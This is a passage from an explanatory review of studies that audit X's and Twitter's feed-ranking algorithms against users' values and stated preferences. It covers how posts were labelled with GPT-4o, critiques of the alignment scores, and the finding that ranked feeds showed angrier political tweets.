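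The finished dataset has 32,370 annotations from 1,079 people, who each rated 30 posts for all 19 values. The 5,211 posts had a median of six readers each. Before starting, readers practised on made-up posts and took a short test of their understanding of the values. To avoid asking 19 questions about every post, the survey moved from broad categories to narrow ones. Readers first chose between outcomes for oneself and outcomes for others or for established institutions, then rated only the values in the branches that seemed relevant.

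Even after the training, readers often disagreed. The 2025 preprint of *Whose Values?* describes a post about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader thought it was about gratitude to those who inspire us, which is close to dependability and caring. Another wrote, "It is about his success." Neither reader was wrong. On a post about a solar storm, one reader saw a helpful warning to others, while another saw the northern lights as a reminder of nature's beauty.

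### Training a model to predict them

Epstein and colleagues compared three versions of the labelling model. The first was GPT-4o with definitions of the values and no further training. The second was GPT-4o fine-tuned (trained further) on the average ratings of the 600 posts on which readers had agreed most, so it predicts how a typical reader would rate a post.

The third version adjusts that prediction to a particular person, using their answers to 25 calibration questions. In each question, the person rates how much a post reflects one value, such as how much "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism. To choose the questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, giving 570 combinations of post and value. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a large table of numbers, to identify 25 patterns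 of disagreement that together explained 86% of the variation between readers. For each pattern, they picked the combination that showed it most strongly.

A random forest then combines the person's 25 answers with the fine-tuned model's scores for the post. It averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, each of which splits the data by a series of simple tests, such as whether the person gave the plates more than 3 for hedonism. Each of the 19 values has its own forest.

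The researchers tested the versions on posts that no version had trained on. They calculated the rank correlation between one person's 19 ratings of a post and the 19 ratings from another source.

| Source compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other readers | 0.260 |
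| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with personal calibration | 0.334 |

The fine-tuned model agrees with a reader about as well as the average of eight or more other people does. Calibrating it to the individual reader improves the agreement, which is some evidence that readers differ in stable ways. If they disagreed only out of carelessness, knowing how someone rated the holiday plates post wouldn't help predict how they rate another.

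Some of the improvement may not come from the personal answers. The forests learned from the ratings of 3,000 posts, so they could also correct mistakes that the fine-tuned model made for everyone. They changed the humility scores most, by 0.77 points on average, followed by the scores for caring and dependability, but none of the 25 questions covers humility or dependability. Retraining the forests without the personal answers would show how much of the gain from 0.294 to 0.334 depends on those answers.

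### Why the agreement figures look so low

Epstein and colleagues argue that their measure, rank correlation, greatly understates agreement because most ratings are zero. Two people with a correlation of only 0.2 may therefore agree more than that number suggests. Suppose two people read the post about the holiday plates. One gives tradition a 1 and everything else 0, and the other gives hedonism a 1 and everything else 0. They agree exactly on 17 values and differ by one point on the other two, yet their rank correlation is about −0.06. If both give zeros throughout, they agree perfectly but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers exclude the case.

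This is a good reason to use the figures only to compare one method with another, as Epstein and colleagues recommend. Their claim that the measure is a rigorous lower bound on agreement seems too strong, because the correlation is also undefined when one person gives all zeros and the other sees several values in the post. Leaving out undefined cases can therefore hide disagreements as well.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a measure that is easier to interpret, the average distance in points from the consensus. They gave GPT-4o definitions of the values and two posts they had scored by hand, then compared its scores with the ratings of 4,562 posts from the same dataset, each of which had at least four readers. GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the readers' average, while a single reader's were 1.07 points from the average of the others. In *Whose Values?*, the fine-tuned model's distance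 was 0.76 points and a single reader's was 1.11.

These results look much better, but the same zeros inflate them. In the preprint, readers gave dominance an average score of 0.47 on posts that GPT-4o had picked out as expressing it and 0.37 on the rest. A labeller that scored every post zero for dominance would therefore be less than half a point from the consensus on average. In the tests by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, GPT-4o was 0.60 points from the consensus and a single reader was 0.63. A model that is closer to the consensus than a single reader hasn't been proven able to recognise a value.

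The preprint's comparison also shows that GPT-4o detected some values much better than others. Readers' average rating for preservation of nature was 3.08 on posts GPT-4o had picked for that value and 0.47 on other posts, so the model was detecting something that people also see. For humility the averages were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference that could be due to chance. These picks came from GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so they don't measure the final model, but they suggest that an audit's result for nature deserves more trust than its result for humility.

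### Errors that averaging removes

An audit can be accurate even if some labels are wrong, because it averages over many posts. Users in *Whose Values?* supplied an average of 207 posts each from the For You feed and 776 from the Following feed. In tests by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, GPT-4o's typical error on one post, with large mistakes weighted more heavily, was 1.45 points. If errors are independent from post to post, the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, to about 0.10 points for a user's For You feed and 0.05 for the Following feed. That is accurate enough to separate common values from rare ones, but not to rank values with nearly equal averages.

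Rating more posts doesn't reduce a bias that affects all of them. If a model overrates caring by half a point on every post, its average for caring will also be half a point too high. This would distort a list of the most common values in a feed. It would do less harm to an estimate of amplification, because adding half a point to both the promoted posts and the rest doesn't change the difference between them.

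Amplification estimates are more vulnerable to a bias that affects some topics more than others. Suppose a model labels every crime report as expressing rule conformity, and the ranker promotes crime reports because people linger on them. The audit would then show the ranker amplifying rule conformity, even if readers saw none in those posts. In *Whose Values?*, readers disagreed with the consensus about as much on For You posts as on Following posts. This offers limited reassurance, because it concerns the size of the disagreements and not their direction.

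Random errors in the labels also bias a regression, the statistical method that Epstein and colleagues use to relate promotion to the values in each post. They pull the estimated effects towards zero, and collecting more posts doesn't correct this. As an invented example, suppose that a one-point rise in caring really lowers a post's promotion by 0.020, and a one-point rise in preservation of nature lowers it by 0.015. If half of the variation in the caring labels is random error, the estimate for caring shrinks to about −0.010. If only a tenth of the variation in the nature labels is random error, the estimate for nature stays near −0.014. Nature then appears to be demoted more strongly than caring. An alignment score depends on the order of such estimates, so uneven random error can change it. The audit combines the 19 values into four components before running the regression, which pools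 some of the random error but also makes it harder to distinguish one value from another.

### When readers see their own values

The people whose judgements the personalised model imitates are another source of bias. Epstein and colleagues found that for eight of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value predicted how readily they saw it in posts. The eight are dominance, resources, achievement, self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

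The X audit uses the personalised method, so projection could affect its alignment scores. Suppose a typical reader would give the posts in Ann's feed an average of 0.7 for caring and 0.6 for achievement. Ann cares a great deal about achievement and sees 0.2 points more of it in every post. Her labels therefore put achievement, at 0.8, above caring, and her feed looks closer to her priorities than it would with a typical reader's labels. Projection of this kind raises the measured alignment between people and the posts available to them. On X that alignment was 0.302, and some of it may come from the labels rather than from whom people chose to follow.

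If Ann sees the same amount of extra achievement in every post, the estimated amplification doesn't change. Suppose a typical reader would rate achievement at 0.7 on average in the posts that the ranker promoted and 0.5 in the rest. Ann would rate it at 0.9 and 0.7, so the difference would still be 0.2. If she instead saw 20% more achievement wherever there was already some, the estimated effect of each point would shrink by a sixth, but a positive effect wouldn't become negative. Projection of this kind is therefore a poor explanation for the score of −0.150 on X, though it could exaggerate the contrast between that score and the positive one for followed accounts. The bias is probably limited, since the model learns how a person reads posts from only 25 answers.

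Whether to correct for projection depends on the purpose of the audit. If Ann sees ambition everywhere, a label that reflects her view is right for judging how the feed seems to her. An auditor who wants to know how X treated the same posts for different people needs common labels. The choice matters for comparisons between political parties, because Republicans in the study were more likely than others to see six of the values in a given post, including hedonism and humility. Running the audit with both kinds of label would show how much its results depend on the reader.

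### Posts that attack a value

On the scale Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use, zero means a post either doesn't express a value or contradicts it. A post that mocks churchgoers and a photo of a sandwich would both get a zero for tradition. The score depends on the attitude a post takes, not on the events it describes. One of the two posts the researchers scored by hand reports the shooting of people carrying white flags, and it gets the maximum of 6 for caring because it condemns what happened.

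The instructions in *Whose Values?* were less clear. One step of the survey asked readers which group of values was most relevant to the post, "either in support of or in opposition to" it. GPT-4o's instructions for screening posts also counted opposing a value as reflecting it. Readers who followed the survey's wording could have given the post about churchgoers a high score for tradition. The audit's labels come from models trained on the readers' ratings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also checked their own labels against these ratings, so some of the 0.95-point error may come from the difference in instructions.

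The table below shows how three methods would score feeds in which every post expresses the same attitude to tradition, with a strength of 4.

| Posts in the feed | Support only | Support or opposition | Opposition scored as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise tradition | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mock tradition | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Have nothing to do with tradition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A devout traditionalist would presumably object most to a feed that mocks tradition. An audit that scores only support for a value would rate that feed as neutral, and one that counts opposition to a value as expression of it would rate the feed as a good match. Both would understate the conflict. Counting opposition as expression can also create a conflict where none exists. A user who ranks tradition last may enjoy posts that mock it, but the audit would record a feed full of her least important value.

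Models can label whether a post favours or opposes a value, as well as whether the value is present. Borenstein and colleagues, cited in *Whose Values?*, trained models on Reddit posts to do both. They found strongly negative attitudes to conformity in forums for vegans and for opponents of monarchy. A score for support alone would have shown only that conformity was missing from those forums.

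## Does X's ranker favour posts that conflict with users' values?

Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranker slightly favoured posts that conflicted with users' values, more so for Democrats than for Republicans. The accounts that their 715 participants followed mostly posted in line with the participants' values, but the ranker favoured the posts from those accounts that did not. It is harder to say what this means for any one user, because the result could come from a ranker that works against each person's values or from one that treats everybody alike.

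### How the audit worked

The researchers recruited active X users in September and October 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They set quotas so that the sample matched the US population on ethnicity, gender and partisanship. Quota sampling isn't random, since researchers accept volunteers until each group is full. Stanford HAI, which helped fund the study, nonetheless describes the participants as randomly selected in its article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People willing to let a browser extension copy their feeds may differ from other users in ways the quotas don't cover, such as how much they already distrust X.

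*Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Whose Values?*, describes the extension the team used a few months earlier. The extension downloaded a user's two feeds at the same time, requesting seven batches of about 30 posts from the For You feed and nine batches of up to 100 from the Following feed. The timing matters because a Following feed collected an hour later would include posts that the ranker never had a chance to show.

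The audit measured promotion only from the in-network inventory. It excluded posts from strangers because nobody outside X can list all the ones the ranker might have chosen. The results therefore apply to only part of the For You feed.

In simplified form, the regression that relates a post's values to its promotion is:

promotion = user's usual level + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₃c₃ + b₄c₄ + error

The model includes the user's usual level, a random effect, because someone who follows 30 accounts will probably see a larger share of their posts promoted than someone who follows 3,000. Each c is a component, a weighted mixture of the 19 value scores, and each b is the estimated effect of that component on promotion. Values such as caring and dependability often occur in the same posts, which makes it hard to separate their associations with promotion in a regression. Using a few mixtures instead avoids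 this problem. The four components captured 90.37% of the variation in the value scores. Epstein and colleagues committed to this model before the analysis by preregistering it, so they are unlikely to have chosen it for its results.

### Which values the ranker promoted

The ranker promoted posts expressing two of Schwartz's four clusters of values and demoted posts expressing the other two.

| Cluster | Coefficient |
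|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.133 |
| Openness to change | 0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 |

Among individual values, the highest coefficients were for rule conformity (0.023), societal security (0.021) and tradition (0.017). The ranker demoted posts expressing caring (−0.012), dependability (−0.009), universal concern (−0.006) and preservation of nature (−0.003).

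The ranker promoted Conservation most and demoted Self-transcendence most, but this difference is lost when Epstein and colleagues combine the two as collectivist values. The collectivist coefficient is close to zero (0.002) because these opposite effects offset each other. The coefficient for individualist values is 0.023, so the two-group comparison makes the ranker look mildly individualist.

Conservation values overlap with conservative politics but are not the same. In the Reddit study by Borenstein and colleagues, expressions of tradition correlated with how conservative a US state was. But a left-wing post demanding that a politician obey the law also expresses rule conformity. A ranker that favoured political news of any kind might well have promoted posts about law and public safety in the weeks before an election.

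The practical size of these effects is unclear because the article doesn't give the units of the coefficients. Suppose the ranker normally promotes 20% of a user's inventory. If the coefficients are changes in probability, a one-point rise in Conservation would increase this to about 33%. If they are changes in log-odds, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, it would increase only to about 22%. The alignment score uses only the order of the coefficients, so it is the same in either case, but it also doesn't measure how strongly the ranker favours some values over others.

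The 19 individual coefficients also contain less information than their number suggests. The regression estimated effects for four components, and the researchers calculated the coefficients for individual values from those:

coefficient of a value = Σ (weight of the value in a component × effect of the component)

As an invented example, suppose caring, dependability and universal concern appear only in the same component, with weights of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3, and that component's effect is −0.02. Their coefficients are then −0.012, −0.009 and −0.006, the same as the published ones. All three come from a single estimate, and their order comes entirely from the weights, which reflect how values vary across posts, not how the ranker treats them. This calculation would not reveal it if the ranker had slightly promoted posts about dependability.

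The real components are more complicated, but four estimates still determine all 19 coefficients. The components leave out less than a tenth of the total variation, but that part could include much of what distinguishes a rare value such as dominance. The general pattern, in which Conservation rises and Self-transcendence falls, is therefore more reliable than the exact position of any single value, but an alignment score depends on all 19 positions.

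### How far the ranker departed from users' values

Epstein and colleagues compared each participant's order of values with the order in which those values appeared in the participant's inventory and the order in which the ranker amplified them. They also calculated a score for the values that participants believed the ranker was amplifying. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a popular account in the researchers' own voice, describes users' values as those expressed in their own posts, but the research article uses the values that users reported.

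The table gives the average scores. The last column converts each average into a rough estimate of how often, for two values picked at random, the comparison favours the one the user considers less important. The estimate assumes that both sets of values follow a normal distribution, and it would be 50% if the two orders were unrelated.

| Comparison with users' own values | Average alignment score | Favours the less important value |
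|---|---|---|
| Inventory, all users | 0.302 | 40% |
| Amplification, all users | −0.150 | 55% |
| Amplification, Democrats | −0.229 | 58% |
| Amplification, Republicans | −0.041 | 51% |
| Amplification in the replication, Democrats | −0.199 | 57% |
| Amplification in the replication, Republicans | +0.037 | 49% |
| Perceived amplification, Democrats | 0.031 | 49% |
| Perceived amplification, Republicans | 0.162 | 45% |

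The average misalignment is small. The ranker favoured the value the user cared about less in 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average score runs from −0.169 to −0.132. If the researchers calculated it in the usual way, its width implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so roughly a quarter of participants had a positive score. Two unrelated rankings of 19 values would often produce a score as low as −0.150 by chance, since such scores have a standard deviation of 0.24. The result describes a tendency across a group, and an individual user with that score could conclude very little from it.

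The difference between the parties is better supported than the claim that the ranker favours posts that conflict with everyone's values. The difference was 0.19 in the main study and 0.24 in a preregistered replication, and Democrats' scores were clearly negative in both. Republicans' scores were close to zero, slightly negative in the main study and slightly positive in the replication. According to the abstract, the ranker amplifies values negatively correlated with those of both parties, but the replication doesn't support this for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the ranker could be aligned for Republicans and misaligned for Democrats, but Republicans' score of +0.037 in the replication is too small to support the claim of alignment.

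The difference between the two scores, −0.229 and −0.041, is a better measure than their ratio, because ratios are unstable when one of the numbers is near zero. Fast Company Middle East reports that the amplified content is "more than four times more misaligned" for Democrats, and the ratio is 5.6. In the replication, the same ratio is about −5.3, which has no sensible interpretation.

Democrats' lower scores appeared only in what the ranker amplified. There was no detectable difference in how well the inventories matched the two parties' values (P = 0.999), so the gap didn't arise because Democrats followed accounts that suited them less.

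Participants' impressions showed a similar gap, but members of both parties thought the ranker mildly favoured their side. These impressions are weak support for the audit's result. Users can't see the posts the ranker left out, so they may have been judging the feed's contents rather than the ranker's effect on them. Democrats may also have rated the ranker less favourably because of X's political reputation.

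404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X serves more "ragebait" to Democrats, but the researchers labelled posts for values, not anger, so none of these scores measures hostility.

### One order for everyone, or one for each user

The meaning of the alignment scores depends on whether the researchers estimated one order of amplified values for all users, one for each party, or one for each person. The audit by Epstein and colleagues, a Brief Report in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, does not make clear which they did. However, it refers to "the amplification coefficient for each value", and its chart of alignment scores refers to a single set of coefficients, which both suggest one order for all users.

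Two users can get very different scores even if the ranker amplifies values in the same order for both. In an example based on the seven published coefficients, Maria's priorities are exactly the reverse of the ranker's order, and Joel's are mixed.

| Value | Place in amplification | Place for Maria | Place for Joel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule conformity | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Societal security | 2 | 6 | 3 |
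| Tradition | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Preservation of nature | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Universal concern | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Dependability | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Caring | 7 | 1 | 2 |

For seven values, the alignment score is 1 − Σd²/56, where d is again the difference between a value's two places. Maria's squared differences add up to 112, so her score is −1. Joel's add up to 50, so his is about +0.11. Their scores differ even though the ranker treated them both the same way.

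A small difference in values would be enough to produce the gap between the parties this way. Suppose the ranker places tradition third and universal concern seventeenth among the 19 values. Two users rank the values identically, except that one puts universal concern third and tradition fifteenth, while the other swaps the two. Their scores would differ by 0.29, more than the 0.19 gap between Democrats and Republicans.

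If the researchers did use one order, we can't tell from the overall average of −0.150 whether the ranker serves people according to their own values, because shuffling the questionnaire answers among users would have produced the same average. It would show only that the ranker's general tendencies conflict with the priorities common among these users.

A single order of values could even hide the fact that a ranker suits everyone. In the following invented example, Tom puts tradition above caring and Clare does the reverse.

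| | Effect on tradition | Effect on caring |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's feed | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Clare's feed | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Average of the two | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The ranker favours posts about tradition in Tom's feed and posts about caring in Clare's, which is what each of them would want. But the effect is stronger in Tom's feed, so on average the ranker favours tradition, and an audit that used the average would wrongly record a conflict for Clare.

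If the researchers instead estimated a separate order of amplification for each party, the gap could come from differences in people's values, in what the ranker does, or in both. They could separate these by scoring Democrats' values against the order in Republicans' feeds. If Democrats also scored about −0.23 on that order, differences in values alone could explain the gap.

Separate estimates for each person would be the best evidence that the ranker favours posts that conflict with individual users' values. They would also be noisier, because each would rely on one person's posts, and the noise would pull the average score towards zero. The real misalignment could then be larger than −0.150. As a compromise, the regression could give each user their own coefficients but draw them towards the group's average, though the resulting scores would still partly reflect the shared order.

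The distinction matters because Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that these replies lead the ranker to amplify more such posts for Democrats in particular. Only separate estimates for each party or person could detect such a difference. With a single order for all users, the gap would be compatible with their explanation but also with a ranker that ignores party.

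A later audit makes it more plausible that X's ranker treats left-leaning and right-leaning users differently. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the For You feed with the Following feed and labelled posts by their politics, toxicity and reach. For right-leaning users, the For You feed held 17.0% less left-leaning content than the Following feed. For left-leaning users the difference was 1.4%, which could have been due to chance. The ranker thus appeared to show right-leaning users less opposing content without showing left-leaning users more sympathetic content. But the audit tested a later version of the ranker and didn't measure Schwartz's values. The difference between the feeds could also come from the For You feed's posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

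### Priorities that most people share

People in most countries rank values in a similar order, which complicates any alignment score. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, using the original list of ten values. Benevolence, which the newer list divides into caring and dependability, came first on average. Self-direction and universalism tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54 ranked them similarly. In 83% of the samples, the correlation with the average order was at least 0.80, and the North American samples were among the closest to that order.

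For the seven values with published coefficients, the ranker's order is nearly the opposite of most people's. It put caring and dependability, which most people rank highest, at the bottom, and tradition, which most people rank near the bottom, near the top. Someone with the worldwide average priorities would score about −0.87 on those seven if values from the same original category are treated as tied. The average over all 19 values is much milder. One likely reason is that the ranker also demotes Self-enhancement, the cluster that contains power, which most people rank last.

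Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who are keen to make a good impression don't rate values as more important than other people do. This makes it less likely that people are giving the answers they think sound best. Group averages also agree across their samples, though individuals vary far more than groups do.

Because users share some priorities, the average score can be some distance from zero for reasons unrelated to any individual. Suppose the value orders of any two users have a correlation of 0.4 on average, and a ranker promotes values in a randomly chosen order. The average alignment score would then be at least as far from zero as −0.150 about one time in three. Testing more users wouldn't help, because they would all be compared with the same order. A replication wouldn't help either if the ranker kept that order. The narrow confidence interval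 reflects only variation between users, so it doesn't account for this possibility.

Personality psychologists face the same problem when they compare people's profiles, which are sets of scores on many traits. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, describes how similarity between two profiles overlaps with normativeness, the degree to which a profile resembles the average person's. *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, recommends dividing each profile into a normative part (the sample average) and a distinctive part (how the person differs from that average), because profiles are otherwise easy to misinterpret.

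For an audit, this would mean subtracting the average user's score for each value from the individual's score, which can give quite a different result. In this invented example, a ranker amplifies tradition most, then dominance, then caring. Lena's scores show how important each value is to her compared with her average across all values.

| Value | Lena's score | Average user's score | Difference |
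|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Tradition | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Dominance | −1.5 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Lena ranks caring first, tradition second and dominance third, so her ordinary alignment score is −0.5. She differs from other users in caring more about tradition, and her score based on that difference is +1. The ranker conflicts with the priorities she shares with nearly everyone but matches the ones that distinguish her from other users.

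The published scores combine two problems that would need different fixes. If most users rank caring near the top of their values and the ranker demotes posts that express it, the feed conflicts with something most users consider important, whether or not the ranker personalises. A company could reduce that conflict by making the same change to everyone's feed. If the ranker instead gets each person's distinctive priorities wrong, the company would have to change how it personalises the feed.

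The positive score for followed accounts needs the same correction, since it too may partly reflect priorities that most people share.

### What is common in a feed and what the ranker adds

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues seem to have found a different pattern in For You feeds in July 2025. Hedonism and stimulation, rather than rule conformity or tradition, were the most strongly expressed values in their 47 participants' feeds. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14 on their measure of strength, compared with 1.55 for values with a social focus.

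Their measure added up the value scores of a feed's posts, giving more weight to those near the top:

strength = Σ (value score of the post / log₂(position + 1))

The top post counts in full, the third counts half and the seventh counts a third. If all 20 posts in a feed had the maximum score of 6, the total would be 42.4. The average for hedonism was 8.86, or about 1.25 points per post, and the average for stimulation was 7.13, or about 1 point per post.

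These figures measure presence (how much of a value a feed contains), not amplification. Hedonism can be the most common value in a feed because the accounts people follow post a lot about food, sport and holidays, even if the ranker leaves out some of those posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say their result supports the view that ranking by engagement prioritises individualistic values, but without a baseline they can't separate the ranker's effect from the supply of posts.

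An invented feed shows how the two measures can diverge.

| Value | Average score in the inventory | Average score in the For You feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1.30 | 1.25 | −0.05 |
| Caring | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Rule conformity | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.06 |

Hedonism is the most present value in the feeds and rule conformity the least, but rule conformity is the most amplified. The two studies' results can therefore both be right. They also partly agree, since the ranker in the 2024 audit promoted Openness to change, the cluster that includes stimulation. The results could also differ because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues included strangers' posts, collected their feeds about nine months later, and labelled each post the same way for every reader.

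The example also shows that a feed can align with a user's values even when the amplification score is negative. A user who ranks the values in the order hedonism, caring, rule conformity would have an alignment score of +1 with this For You feed, because the feed has them in the same order, but an amplification score of −0.5. The ranker made the feed match her priorities less closely than the inventory did, but not by enough to change the order.

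Epstein and colleagues report scores for the inventory and for amplification, but not for the For You feed itself. The inventory's alignment was positive (0.302), so unless the ranker's preferences are strong, the posts from followed accounts that reach the For You feed probably still match users' values better than chance. Stanford HAI writes that the For You page "quickly grows misaligned with the user’s values", but the audit collected each feed only once, so it couldn't measure change over time.

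A comparison by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues comes closer to testing whether X ranks against the individual. They ranked the posts in each participant's feed by the values the participant had asked for, then compared that order with X's. The average correlation was 0.06, where −1 would mean X had exactly reversed the participant's wishes, and individual results ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. On average, X's order was thus nearly unrelated to what people asked for, rather than opposed to it. The comparison covered only posts that X had already selected for the feed, so it can't detect a conflict at the earlier stage that Epstein and colleagues studied. It also used the settings participants chose for their feeds, which correlate only loosely with their general values.

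## Do users want the posts the ranker selects?

People's general values indicate only indirectly whether they want a particular post. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users directly and found that they slightly preferred the ranker's selection to the newest posts from accounts they followed, but that this preference reversed for political posts.

### Twenty tweets, rated one at a time

In February 2023, the researchers used CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid online work, to recruit US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked feed, covering the screen so that the participant couldn't read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that participant followed.

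Participants then rated both sets in one shuffled list. They judged how angry, anxious, happy and sad each tweet's author seemed, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. The last question for each tweet was whether they wanted to be shown others like it (yes, indifferent or no). The survey took about half an hour. People could take part up to four times, so the 806 participants produced 1,730 completed surveys.

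Milli and colleagues scored a yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and a no as −1. Suppose Priya says yes to seven of the ranker's ten tweets, no to one, and is indifferent to two. Her average for the ranked feed is 0.6. If she says yes to six of the newest tweets and no to two, her average for those is 0.4, and her difference is +0.2. The effect of the ranker is the average of these differences:

effect = average over participants of (mean score in ranked feed − mean score in newest-first feed)

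Comparing each person with themselves matters because some people say yes to almost everything. Priya's tendency to say yes raises both of her averages, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

The researchers used a permutation test to check whether an effect could be due to chance. If the two feeds were alike, it wouldn't matter which of a participant's two averages was labeled "ranked". The test therefore decides at random whether to swap each participant's labels, recalculates the effect, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled results that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

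The team preregistered 26 outcomes. If the ranker had no effect, about one would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, but twenty passed. The researchers then applied a correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flukes among the results that pass. They report that all twenty still pass with that rate limited to 1%, so probably none of them is a fluke.

### Angrier tweets, and a small difference in what people wanted

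The percentages below simplify the answers, while the effects use the full scales.

| Outcome | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets expressing any anger | 18% | 26% | +0.47 |
| Political tweets expressing any anger | 52% | 62% | +0.75 |
| Tweets attacking the other political side | 9% | 12% | +0.24 |
| Political tweets that made readers feel worse about their opponents | 34% | 38% | −0.17 (feeling towards opponents) |
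| Tweets users wanted | 63% | 65% | +0.06 |
| Political tweets users wanted | 60% | 56% | −0.18 |

The effects look larger in standard deviations than in percentages because the standard deviations are those of participants' averages, which vary much less than single tweets do. An effect of 0.47 standard deviations on anger is a rise of about 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The political tweets the ranker showed were angrier and more partisan than those in the newest-first feed, though there weren't noticeably more of them. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when they had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, so the result doesn't depend on readers mistaking disagreement for anger.

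The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, anxious or sad, reasoning that platforms keep the changes that bring users back. Readers did report more happiness (0.12), but they also reported more anger (0.27), anxiety (0.12) and sadness (0.09). People may return to a feed that heightens both pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarises the audit as showing that the timeline "amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want". This overstates the result, because users wanted more than half of the political tweets that the ranker chose. They rejected 22% of them, compared with 16% of those in the newest-first feed.

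### What each view can claim

Someone who trusts engagement as a measure of what users want can cite the +0.06. Participants rated the tweets in a shuffled list, with time to think, and still slightly preferred the ranker's, even though only 57% of those came from accounts they followed, compared with 69% in the newest-first feed. The rest of the newest-first tweets were presumably mostly retweets. People also spend more time on Twitter with the ranked feed, so their behaviour is consistent with their stated preference for the feed as a whole.

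The critic can point to the −0.18, and can add that +0.06 is a small gain for a ranker with years of records on each user. Per hundred tweets, the ranker showed users two more that they wanted than a newest-first feed, which doesn't try to predict what anyone wants.

Both figures can be right because the ranker does better outside politics. If a fifth of the tweets were political, the average score for the others would have to rise by about 0.045 points to produce the overall gain of 0.023. Engagement would then be a fair guide to which jokes and football clips people want, but a bad one for political tweets. That fits some platforms' practice, described earlier, of treating political posts differently.

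The −0.18 may partly reflect users rejecting tweets from political opponents rather than objecting to hostility. For left-leaning participants, who made up 77% of the sample, the ranker doubled the share of political tweets that leaned right, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning participants, the share that leaned left stayed at 21%. Dislike of opponents is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because users would have to score opponents' tweets more than a full point lower than other political tweets, on a scale from −1 to 1. But this possibility makes the result less flattering to users than the usual account, in which an algorithm shows angry posts to people who would prefer civil ones.

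Engagement also may not explain everything the ranker did. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, wrote about 8% of the tweets at the top of participants' ranked feeds and less than 1% of those in their newest-first feeds. Milli and colleagues note that this amplification was abnormally high, and no other account came close. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the company did intervene, part of the measured effect came from a staff decision rather than from predictions of what users would do.

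### A feed rebuilt from the answers

The researchers also used the answers to simulate a different ranker. They took the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated, ranked them by answer (yes, then indifferent, then no), and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Participants had said yes to nearly two-thirds of their tweets, so a typical person's simulated feed contained only tweets they had said yes to.

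All the effects below are relative to the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranked feed | Feed ranked by stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Attacks on the other political side | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Reader's feeling towards opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Stated preference | +0.06 | +1.11 |

The last row is large by construction because the simulation sorted tweets by the same answers used to score it, so it shows the maximum possible improvement over the newest-first feed. Among these twenty tweets, Twitter's ranker achieved about 6% of that improvement. A real platform would have to predict the answers. If its predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 with what people say, the figure one platform gave for its own surveys, it could expect roughly a fifth of the maximum improvement, which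 is more than three times what Twitter's ranker achieved. This estimate is crude, and the correlation comes from a different platform.

The simulated feed is still a little angrier than the newest-first feed, with an anger score of +0.11. But about half of its candidate tweets came from the ranker, and ten tweets drawn at random from the same pool would have scored about +0.24, so people's choices made the feed less angry than a random selection.

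The simulated feed was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. It also contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% in Twitter's feed. Participants disliked animosity mainly when it was aimed at their own side. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side after reading.

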